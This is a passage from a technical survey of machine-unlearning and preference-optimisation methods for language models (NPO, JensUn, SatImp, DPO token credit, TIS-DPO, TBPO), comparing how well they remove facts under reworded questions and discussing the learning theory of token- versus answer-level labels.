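| Difference between two word-sequence tables | 54–63 | 39.7 |
| Nouns | 67–68 | 35.4 |
| Entropy | 67–68 | 39.4 |
| SatImp | 67–68 | 60.7 |
| ATWU | 75 | 78.1 |

Confidence-weighted ascent chose the fact words less often than chance would, because it gives the most weight to predictable grammar. It still beat every method that used plain gradient ascent, including entropy weighting. SatImp, which uses a saturated loss, identified the fact words about as well as entropy weighting did but scored 21 points higher.

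The noun method came close to ATWU on extraction strength, where the gap between kept and forgotten authors was 0.712 for the noun method and 0.717 for ATWU. But it scored less than half as much as ATWU when the judge graded answers to reworded questions.

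## Whether the removal reaches paraphrases

Rewording can defeat a penalty in two ways. A user can reword the question, and only a test with reworded questions can reveal this failure. The model can also answer the training question by stating the fact in different words. A test with the training question can reveal this, provided that the grader judges the answer's meaning instead of just matching words.

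### Losing a sentence but not the fact

TOFU includes a question about which book by Xin Lee Williams resembles "The Town That Drowned". The original answer is "One other book written by Xin Lee Williams is 'The Village That Vanished'". Li and colleagues, in their work on the model's own likely answers, found that NPO cut this answer's probability to 0.17, but the model still gave the title by starting a sentence with it. Training had penalised the title after "Williams is", but not at the start of an answer.

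Even a guarantee about every token would not prevent this. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, penalise each token of the forget text until it no longer dominates its most likely alternatives. They prove that if at least a share 1−α of an answer's T tokens have a probability of at most ρ, each given the original preceding text, then

π(y|x) ≤ ρ^⌈(1−α)T⌉

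The brackets around the exponent mean that it is rounded up. If 18 of 20 tokens have a probability of at most one half, the model will write the answer fewer than four times in a million. The bound covers only that exact answer, so other sentences that state the fact could still be likely.

Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, measured how much unlearning reduced the probability of the correct answer when questions about famous people, such as Stephen King, were asked in new forms. Refusal training on questions and answers reduced it by 58% on similar questions, 34% on fill-in-the-blank questions and only 5% on multiple-choice ones. Gradient ascent on ordinary text reduced it by 49% on fill-in-the-blank questions and 20% on multiple-choice ones. DPO and NPO showed similar patterns.

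In a multiple-choice test, the model answers with a letter such as "A", which training never penalised. A model that knew nothing would still give the right letter some probability, so the reduction should be smaller on this kind of test, but guessing alone can't explain a reduction as small as 5%. The methods also used different kinds of training text, so the results don't show whether token-level or sequence-level training carries over better.

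Ye and colleagues propose editing the model's parameters directly so that it treats one person as another, for example Stephen King as Donald Trump. This changes how the model recognises the subject, however the question is phrased.

### Evidence for spurious unlearning

Li and colleagues call it "spurious unlearning" when standard scores indicate success but the model still conveys the unwanted fact. They argue that gradient ascent and NPO cause this by moving probability from the original answer to the model's other confident answers, which are often rewordings.

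To test whether removal reaches paraphrases, researchers collected a range of answers from the original model on the 10% TOFU task and sorted them by probability. A language model then judged how close each was in meaning to the original answer. The most likely fifth were the closest. Answers from a model trained with NPO were nearly as close as that top fifth, and considerably closer than answers from a model retrained without the forgotten authors, so guessing from the question can't explain all of the similarity.

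They also tracked the probabilities of the original model's alternative answers during unlearning. Both gradient ascent and NPO at first made the most likely alternatives more probable. Gradient ascent later lowered their probabilities too as the model broke down, but they stayed likely under NPO. This is good evidence that rewordings gain some of the probability that the unlearned answer loses, which Li and colleagues call the squeezing effect.

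The judge's scores are less reliable because its instructions contradict themselves. They define a score of 5 both as identical meaning and as successful unlearning. Li and colleagues treat high similarity as a sign of remaining knowledge when they analyse NPO, but as success when they evaluate their own methods. The probability measurements and the example answers don't depend on these instructions.

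### Penalising what the model believes

Their remedy also penalises the model's "beliefs", meaning the tokens or answers that it would give most confidently. At each position, the token version replaces the single penalised token with a mixture:

t = (1−λ)e + λq

Here e puts all the weight on the original token, and q is the model's current distribution over its k most likely tokens, rescaled to add up to one. Training lowers the log-probability of each token in proportion to its weight in t. With λ at 0, this is gradient ascent. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the 10% task, the chosen values were 0.2 for λ and 10 for k.

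The formula penalises the alternatives less than this description suggests. A step of size one changes a token's logit by its probability minus its weight in t. If P is the total probability of the k tokens, an alternative's logit falls only when λ is larger than P. In the soup example, "good" and "fine" together have probability 0.9. Gradient ascent on "good" raises the logit of "fine" by 0.30, and the token version with λ = 0.2 and k = 2 still raises it by 0.23. For a memorised answer, where ten tokens hold nearly all the probability, the update is close to gradient ascent at 80% strength.

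A temperature setting can flatten q, which puts more of the penalty on less likely alternatives. Li and colleagues found that the likely alternatives became steadily less probable during training. The formula alone doesn't explain this, so the temperature or spillover through shared parameters probably contributed.

Li and colleagues' whole-answer version adds several answers sampled from the model to the forget set for each forget question, so it also covers contexts that the original answer doesn't contain. These answers can be sampled once before training or resampled as the model changes.

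The table gives their results for the 8-billion-parameter model when it had to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. "Removal" combines four measures of memorisation, two of which use a paraphrase of the original answer. Higher is better in every column.

| Method | Removal, 1% | Utility, 1% | Removal, 5% | Utility, 5% | Removal, 10% | Utility, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
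| NPO | 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Token version | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Whole-answer version | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

The whole-answer version did slightly better on removal each time. But it uses the same loss as the token version and applies it to the sampled answers as well as the originals, so the comparison measures the effect of adding the model's own text, not of using a sequence-level loss.

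Adding sampled answers to other losses had little effect on the overall score, which combines removal and utility. The score rose from 0.50 to 0.52 with gradient ascent and from 0.52 to 0.54 with confidence-weighted ascent, and stayed at 0.63 with NPO. Two of the four removal measures use only the original wording, so this score may understate the benefit for reworded answers.

Both versions also worked on hazardous knowledge, lowering accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 64% to 26%, about what guessing would give. MMLU accuracy fell from 58% to 52% with the token version and to 54% with the whole-answer version, compared with 44% for NPO.

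The token version takes about as long to train as simpler methods. The whole-answer version is slower because the model has to generate text, and its memory use grows with the number of samples. More than five samples per question did not fit on a single 80 GB GPU.

The example answers suggest that neither version removes facts reliably. One question is whether Aysha Al-Hashim's books are available in languages other than English, and the original answer is that they have been widely translated. After training, both versions still answered that her books were available in many languages. Li and colleagues count these answers as successes because they no longer name the languages, but the answers are still correct. On the question about the author who writes in English, the token version named a Taiwanese dialect instead, and the whole-answer version wrote a long, garbled sentence that named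 no language.

### Counting the worst answer

*Unlearning That Lasts* tests reworded questions more strictly. Other language models write nine versions of each forget question in RWKU and fifteen of each in a new set of 100 questions about historical events. The model being tested answers each version once on its own and once after three unrelated questions and their answers. A judge counts the fact as known if any of the answers is correct.

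The next table compares accuracy on RWKU's original questions with this worst-case score, for a model trained to forget ten people.

| Training | Original questions | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 78.6% |
| Gradient ascent, low learning rate | 40.5% | 68.7% |
| DPO | 28.2% | 42.0% |
| NPO | 24.4% | 50.4% |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.0% | 22.1% |

Part of each increase comes from giving the model more attempts, since the score rises even without unlearning. It is fairer to compare each score with the original model's on the same test. By that measure, NPO left 40% of the knowledge on the original questions and 64% in the worst case, while DPO left 46% and 53%. Gradient ascent with a retain loss appeared to remove everything on the original questions but left 28% in the worst case.

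On fill-in-the-blank questions, the share left by DPO and NPO stayed at a little over half in both tests. So rewording does not always reduce apparent forgetting, and how much it does depends on the type of question as well as the method. On the historical questions, RMU's score rose most, by 43 percentage points, while the score of the model before unlearning rose by 31.

### JensUn

*Unlearning That Lasts* also introduces JensUn, which trains the model to answer forget questions with "No idea". It repeats this phrase to the length of the original answer and calculates a loss at each token. The loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions P and Q:

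JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

M is the average of P and Q, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of difference, which can grow without limit, unlike the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If the target token has probability q, the absolute values of the loss's gradient with respect to the logits sum to q(1−q) log((1+q)/q), compared with 2(1−q) for the ordinary loss.

When q is 0.01, these totals are 0.05 and 1.98, so JensUn pushes the model only very weakly towards the refusal at first, while the refusal is still unlikely. When q is 0.5, they are 0.27 and 1. A second loss of the same kind keeps the model's predictions on retain questions close to the original model's. This retain loss has no effect at the start, because the two models are identical, so it would not counter a strong initial push towards the refusal.

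The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the historical questions. Every method used five rewordings of each question for training, and different language models wrote the test versions. "Refusal, KL loss" trains the model towards a fixed phrase, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the loss. The last column gives the win rate against the original model's answers to ordinary instructions.

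| Method | Facts known, worst case | Other facts known | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 60.1% | 50% |
| DPO | 32% | 54.3% | 42% |
| NPO | 6% | 44.8% | 27% |
| SimNPO | 32% | 50.4% | 10% |
| RMU | 12% | 59.1% | 37% |
| Refusal, KL loss | 1% | 51.3% | 36% |
| JensUn | 0% | 56.0% | 48% |

JensUn and the KL loss suppressed the facts about equally well, but JensUn did much less damage to the model's answers. The shape of the token-level loss therefore affected answer quality more than it affected whether the suppression extended to paraphrases. NPO and SimNPO both use one weight per answer but gave very different results, so whether a method weights tokens or whole answers doesn't predict the outcome here.

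Training for more epochs without the rewordings gave broadly similar removal. JensUn still reached 0% and NPO reached 3%, but NPO's accuracy on other facts fell from 52.6% to 16.4%. Much of NPO's success on reworded questions may therefore come from general damage to the model.

A model can also have a low worst-case score and still retain the knowledge. After further fine-tuning on unrelated facts, the model trained with the KL loss could again answer 40% of the forget questions, compared with 3% for the model trained with JensUn. This suggests that JensUn removed the facts more thoroughly or at least made them harder to recover.

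### Questions that leave out the name

Rewordings written by a language model usually still name the subject. Peleg and colleagues test questions that don't, such as reverse and indirect questions about the Challenger disaster. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model only on direct questions, it could answer 16% of the direct questions after NPO, but 92% of the reverse ones. After RMU, it could answer 4% of the direct questions and all of the reverse ones. After JensUn, it could answer none of the direct questions and 12% of the reverse ones.

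They then added reverse questions and a more varied retain set to the training data. With NPO, the figure for reverse questions fell to 0%, and only 12% of the facts still came out under at least one wording, even counting indirect questions, which were still absent from training. RMU barely improved. For NPO, changing the training text did more for unseen wordings than one would expect from any small adjustment to the loss.

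Their tuning runs on this data come closest to comparing answer weights with token weights on unseen questions. The table shows four methods at settings where they preserved roughly the same amount of other knowledge.

| Method | Weight set for each | Facts known, worst case | Other questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 100% | 51.1% |
| NPO | answer | 20% | 40.9% |
| SimNPO | answer | 72% | 42.9% |
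| Confidence-weighted ascent | token | 44% | 42.5% |
| SatImp | token | 88% | 42.8% |

The gap between the best and worst results is far larger than any consistent effect of the unit could explain. The answers in this dataset are short, often just a name or a number, so using one weight per answer is nearly the same as using one per token. The differences must come mainly from the formulas, the reference model that only NPO uses, and the tuning. Changing only the weight of the retain loss moved the figure for confidence-weighted ascent between 44% and 72%. Gradient ascent with a retain loss and a very low learning rate did better than all four methods, leaving 4% of the facts and 45.2% accuracy on other questions.

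Nobody appears to have run a controlled experiment that applies the same formula to the same long answers, with one weight per token in one run and one per answer in the other, and then tests rewordings of both the questions and the answers. ATWU tests reworded questions, but its comparisons also change which tokens the training penalises, so they don't isolate the effect of weighting by token or by answer.

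Suppressing a fact under every wording can also leave the model unable to answer sensibly. After Peleg and colleagues used JensUn to remove four topics in turn, 77% of the Llama model's answers to questions about the removed facts were gibberish. Their revised method, JensUn++, trains the model to refuse in a complete sentence. In half of the training cases the refusal comes at once, and in the rest it follows the first part of the original answer, so the model also learns to stop after it has begun to reveal the fact. This left 3% of the facts known in the worst case and produced no gibberish. Questions in French or Spanish and role-playing prompts, all absent from training, did not raise the 3% figure.

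### How much depends on keywords

Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, found that unlearning can work with very little text. They applied RMU to a 7-billion-parameter model, using biology articles as the forget set. The full set lowered accuracy on WMDP's hazardous biology questions from 65% to 31%, and a random 5% of the articles, with more passes over the data, lowered it to 28%. MMLU scores were about the same in both cases. NPO also needed only about 5%.

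Pal and colleagues then asked OpenAI's o1 model to pick out the words in these smaller sets that were most relevant to biosecurity. They deleted everything else and trained on the remaining words in their original order for 300 epochs. This achieved most of the effect of training on the full sentences. They conclude that a few important words may account for much of the unlearning.

The result supports penalising only the words that carry a fact, but it doesn't show that the effect reaches paraphrases. The test uses fixed multiple-choice questions, which may contain the same technical terms as the articles. The result also may not apply to NPO or gradient ascent, because they lower token probabilities, while RMU scrambles the model's internal representations.

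A model might even learn to write nonsense whenever it sees a keyword. Pal and colleagues' models did so when asked to continue passages full of biological terms. Peleg and colleagues saw something similar after using RMU to train a model on direct questions. The training disrupted the model's answers to unrelated questions containing capitalized "Challenger", but not lowercase "challenger". The same model could answer every reverse question about the Challenger disaster, so RMU had probably tied the disruption to the name without removing the facts.

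## What learning theory says about labels on answers and on tokens

Labels on whole answers take less work to collect than labels on words, so it matters how much the word labels add. Most of the theory concerns efficiency, meaning how many labelled answers training needs. Some of it concerns fluency, and very little concerns whether a model trained not to say something also avoids saying it in new words.

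### Finding one bad word by averaging

Suppose a model writes answers of 200 tokens. At one position it writes an insult 20% of the time and a polite word otherwise. At each of the other 199, it picks between two equally likely, harmless words, such as "also" and "too", independently of whether it writes the insult. An answer scores 0 if it contains the insult and 1 if it doesn't, so the average score is 0.8.

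A simple reinforcement learning method samples an answer, subtracts this average (the baseline) from its score, and multiplies the ordinary upward push on every token by the difference. The multiplier is −0.8 for an insulting answer and +0.2 for a polite one. The table shows how the logits change if each can move independently. The averages account for polite answers being four times as common as insulting ones.

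| Logit | Insulting answer | Polite answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | −0.64 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| "Also", if the model wrote it | −0.40 | +0.10 | 0 |
| "Also", if the model wrote "too" | +0.40 | −0.10 | 0 |

On average, training doesn't change the harmless word's logit, even though nobody marked the insult. The logit still moves at random, typically by 0.2 per answer. Averaging over 100 answers reduces this to 0.02, an eighth of the change in the insult's logit. But there are 199 such positions, and training must average about 310 answers before the change in the insult's logit exceeds their combined random movement. A label on the insult itself would remove this noise. Without the baseline, the average change at a harmless word would still be zero, because the model writes "also" and "too" equally often, but the random movements would be more than twice as large.

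Averaging also uses the scores slowly. A learner that knew a single word was at fault could look for a word whose presence matches the scores exactly. After 20 answers, the chance that any harmless word matches by luck is less than one in 2,000, though about 1% of the time none of the 20 answers would contain the insult. In this example, the answer labels contain nearly all the information that token labels would, but the training method leaves much of it unused.

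The cancellation fails when training applies gradient ascent to a fixed set of bad answers. If a share f of them contains "also" and the model gives the word a probability of p, the word's logit changes by p − f on average. With one stored answer that contains "also", f is 1 and every step lowers the logit. With many stored answers, f and p might both start at 0.5, which makes the first average change zero, but this balance is unstable. If p falls to 0.49, the average change becomes −0.01, which lowers p further and makes the next change larger. When the model writes new answers at each step, f falls along with p and the average change stays at zero. Good answers that contain the same harmless words can restore the balance too, if training gives them enough weight.

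Averaging does not always isolate the word that a person would mark. In the answer about bread, the model wrote "you" with a probability of 0.02 and then "idiot" with a probability of 0.5. If it never insults anyone otherwise, the expected score is 0.99 before "you", 0.5 after it and 0 after "idiot". The change in expected score at each token, called the token's advantage, is −0.49 for "you" and −0.50 for "idiot". Averaging therefore penalizes the two words almost equally, even though half the continuations of "you" are polite.

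### Labels on results and on steps

In work on mathematical reasoning, outcome supervision means labeling the final result, and process supervision means labeling each step. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports that Lightman and colleagues used each kind of label to train models to judge solutions, and that step labels improved performance by about 8%. But a program checked the final answers, while people checked the steps. The two kinds of label also measured different things, because a solution can reach the right answer through a faulty step.

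Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that any advantage of step labels probably comes from limitations of the training methods. They assume that one fixed policy (here, a model) produced all the data, that an answer's score is the sum of unseen scores for its steps, and that the true scoring function is among the candidates the learner considers. The learner picks the step scores whose totals best match the labels, then passes them to any method designed for step labels. With high probability, the error in predicting a new policy's average score is at most about

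H^(3/2) · √( C · log(|R|/δ) / n )

where H is the number of steps, n the number of labelled answers, |R| the number of candidate scoring functions and δ the allowed chance of failure. C measures coverage, the largest factor by which the new policy takes any step more often than the old one did.

A fitted step score that is too high early in an answer can cancel one that is too low later, so the total can be right even when the step scores are badly wrong. Jia and colleagues show that such errors change some of the totals when many different routes lead to the same situation and continue from it in the same ways.

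"No harder" has a loose meaning in this theory. For 200 steps, H^(3/2) is about 2,800, and offsetting that factor would take eight million times as many answers. This is an upper limit, and the number actually needed may be far lower. The theorem rules out exponential growth in that number with length, provided that C is small.

For language models, C may be enormous. Suppose the old policy chooses between two words at random at each of 200 positions, and the new one always picks the better word. If only the position matters, the new policy takes each good step twice as often, so C is 2. But the next token in a language model depends on all the text so far, so two answers no longer share a context once they differ by a word. C then compares the probabilities of whole answers and reaches 2^200. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they extend their analysis to DPO. The bound is useless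 in that case, but answer labels may still work, because the bound doesn't account for how a network shares what it learns across similar contexts.

Later work found cases where step labels do help. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) constructs one in which every step offers two actions and the learner sees a single label for the whole answer. The label is either 0 or H, the number of steps, and its average equals the total reward. With 200 steps and rewards of 0 and 1, one step changes the expected label by only 1, while the label is always either 0 or 200. Measuring that step's effect with a typical error as small as the effect would take about 40,000 answers. Token labels therefore help most when many small faults add up to a bad score. Tone may be such a fault, but it is hard to label token by token. For a learner that collects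 its own data during training, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a fundamental separation between feedback on each step and feedback on the whole answer.

A developer who can have the model finish an answer many times from any point can use the results to label each step. Jia and colleagues prove that a token's advantage is a valid reward, while rewarding the expected score after the token can lead to a worse policy. In the bread answer, the expected score is 0.99 after each harmless opening word. A model rewarded this way could raise its total just by writing more harmless words.

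All these results are about efficiency. They measure a policy by its average score on the task, and they don't cover how gradient training reaches that policy or how it affects the model on other text. ATWU's recovery theorem does cover harm to the retain set.

### The token credit inside DPO

DPO uses only labels on whole answers, but Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that it also defines a score for every token. At the optimum,

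β log [π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the text so far, a is the next token, and s′ is the text with that token added. r is the token's reward, and V is the future reward expected from a given point, less a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The right side is the token's advantage. Over a whole answer, the values of V cancel except the first, which is the same for both answers to a prompt. The DPO margin is therefore the difference between the two answers' total rewards, and each token's credit is β times its log ratio. If training with β at 0.1 lowers the probability of "idiot" from 0.5 to 0.05 and leaves that of "bread" unchanged, their credits are −0.23 and 0.

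Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can represent any reward for individual tokens in this way, up to changes that leave the preferences the same. Training may not find the right one, however. If a 200-token answer should have a total credit of −2, training could put all of it on the insult or −0.01 on every token, and the loss on that pair would be identical. Only other pairs, in which the harmless words appear in preferred answers, can favour putting all of it on the insult.

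There is encouraging but limited evidence that DPO can assign credit to the right tokens. Rafailov and colleagues used it to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on summaries of Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and "entry level" to "management". The credits assigned to the wrong words stood out, while those for the other words hardly changed. The test was qualitative, and a planted factual error is easier to locate than a fault such as rudeness.

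The same analysis gives another reason why preferred answers can lose probability. Averaged over text that the reference model would write, the log ratio is never positive, and it is negative whenever the trained model differs from the reference model. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers first, so it tends to write text like them. Some loss of probability on these answers is then unavoidable as the model changes. This loss should make the model less fluent only to the extent that the probability moves to worse text.

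Token credit is less promising for new wordings. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) analyses how training on one answer changes the score of another. Part of the effect is an inner product between the logit pushes of a token in one answer and a token in the other. In the earlier soup example, this product is +0.26 for "good" with itself and −0.44 for "good" with "fine". The shift from "good" to "fine" therefore tends to carry over to similar answers. The analysis lets only the final layer learn, so it leaves out changes in earlier layers that could make the model treat the two words alike.

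### Estimating token weights from answer labels

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *T-REG* that DPO learns to assign credit to individual tokens without direct guidance. They prompt a language model to rewrite each answer, once to make it better and once to make it worse, and use the difference in token probabilities under the two prompts as an extra training signal. This raised win rates over DPO by up to 3.8 and 4.4 percentage points on two instruction-following tests.

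Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, derive weights from importance sampling, which estimates an average over one dataset from samples of another by reweighting them. They imagine an ideal dataset in which every next token has the same expected reward, so that DPO's equal treatment of tokens would be right. To correct for the difference between this dataset and the real one, they multiply each token's log ratio in the DPO loss by

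w = exp( μ · clip( log [π⁺/π⁻], −0.5, 1.5 ) )

π⁺ and π⁻ are the token's probabilities under two extra models, one that favours good answers and one that favours bad ones. The clip function limits the log ratio to the given range, and μ is 1 for preferred answers and −1 for rejected ones. In a rejected answer, the weights run from 0.22 for the best tokens to 1.65 for the worst. A word that both models find equally likely has a weight of 1, so harmless words still get a substantial penalty.

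The table shows how often LLaMA2-7B gave safe answers to harmful requests after training on the PKU-SafeRLHF preference data, according to an automatic judge.

| Source of the weights | Safe answers |
|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 74.4% |
| Same model with good and bad prompts | 75.9% |
| Models fine-tuned on good or bad answers | 89.6% |
| Models trained with DPO, normal and reversed | 96.7% |
| Equal weights | 74.9% |
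| Random weights | 21% |

The comparison with equal weights is a good test, because the preference pairs and the rest of the loss stayed the same. Helpfulness scores were about the same. The best version requires two extra DPO runs, but no new labels. The result for random weights is harder to interpret, because Liu and colleagues drew them from between the clipping limits. If those limits were −0.5 and 1.5, a quarter of the weights were negative and trained tokens in the wrong direction.

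Other methods also keep the answer's label but change how strongly it affects each token. *GAW-PO* (2026) reduces the penalty on a token in a rejected answer when its gradient resembles that of preferred answers, because penalising the token would interfere with learning those answers. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) does something similar for wrong solutions to mathematics problems. In *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026), the answer's score determines whether training makes its tokens more or less likely, and gradients from a reward model determine how strongly. When an answer named a search engine without enough clues, "Google" got a higher weight, so training suppressed it more.

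### A preference at every position

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, object that reweighting still defines the preference over whole answers. Their method, Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization (TBPO), assumes a preference at each position. It compares the first token of the preferred answer with the first token of the rejected one, then the second with the second, until the shorter answer ends. Each position has its own loss, from a family based on Bregman divergences that includes DPO's, so a large margin at one position doesn't weaken training at another. The two tokens follow different text, so the method includes a correction. If the preferred answer was already better by that point, the method attributes less of the difference to the next token.

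Nguyen and colleagues prove that a flexible enough model that minimises this loss has the best possible next-token probabilities at every point, if their preference model is right, which is a strong condition. They calculate the probability that a whole answer is preferred by multiplying its probabilities of winning at each position. For two equally good answers of 200 tokens, this gives each a 2^−200 chance of winning, although each should win half the time. A label preferring a whole answer doesn't imply that it wins at every position. TBPO's matching of tokens by position is also crude. If the bread answer is paired with "The bread needs salt and more water", TBPO compares "idiot" with "more" and the harmless "and" after the insult with "water".

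It still did well in their experiments. The table gives average scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning. TDPO is an earlier token-level version of DPO.

| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 55.6 | 63.8 |
| DPO | 59.3 | 66.2 |
| TDPO | 58.4 | 67.9 |
| TIS-DPO | 59.7 | 66.8 |
| TBPO, best version | 61.0 | 70.5 |

On 100 further prompts, TIS-DPO produced the least varied answers of any method by two of three measures, while TBPO gave the best balance across the three. Better credit assignment therefore doesn't guarantee varied writing. The experiments measured general quality, not how well TBPO removes a particular fault.

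### Errors on the model's own text

A dataset can have a correct label on every token and still lack the text that only the model would write. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) analysed this problem for programs that learn to drive or play games by copying an expert. If a learner errs with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters, its total loss over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. This is because one mistake can take the learner into a situation the training data didn't cover, where it may keep making mistakes.

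They cite an example in which each prediction depends on the previous output. A learner with an error rate of 0.1% after correct outputs would make an average of 0.2 mistakes in 200 steps if someone corrected each mistake, but about 18 if it continued from its own outputs. If the error rate is instead ε when the learner continues from its own outputs, the extra loss over T steps is at most uTε, where u is the most loss that a single mistake can add if the expert then takes over. This helps when mistakes are easy to recover from, but not when one mistake ruins everything that follows.

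Their algorithm, DAgger, runs the learner, gets the right action from the expert for each situation the learner reached, adds these examples to the dataset and trains again. This fits with what Welleck and colleagues found, that penalties on generated text prevented loops better than penalties on Wikipedia articles. The match isn't exact, because a penalty only rules out a wrong action, while DAgger's expert supplies the right one.

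Errors also don't have to compound. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proves that the number of examples required to copy an expert need not grow with the length of the task, if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the learner trains with the logarithmic loss, which language models already use. But this guarantee is for copying good behaviour, and a fixed set of bad answers contains no expert to copy.

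*Sequence-level Large Language Model Training with Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Feng, Rawal and colleagues, 2025) reports a small experiment comparing sources of bad text, in which a 3-billion-parameter model was trained to prefer human answers to several worse ones. When the model had written the worse answers itself and a program had ranked them by similarity to the human answer, the trained model's answers beat human ones in 64.3% of comparisons. Without the ranking they won 56.0%, about the same as the 55.5% for DPO with an unhelpful answer written by GPT-3.5. The ranking evidently mattered more here than who had written the bad text.
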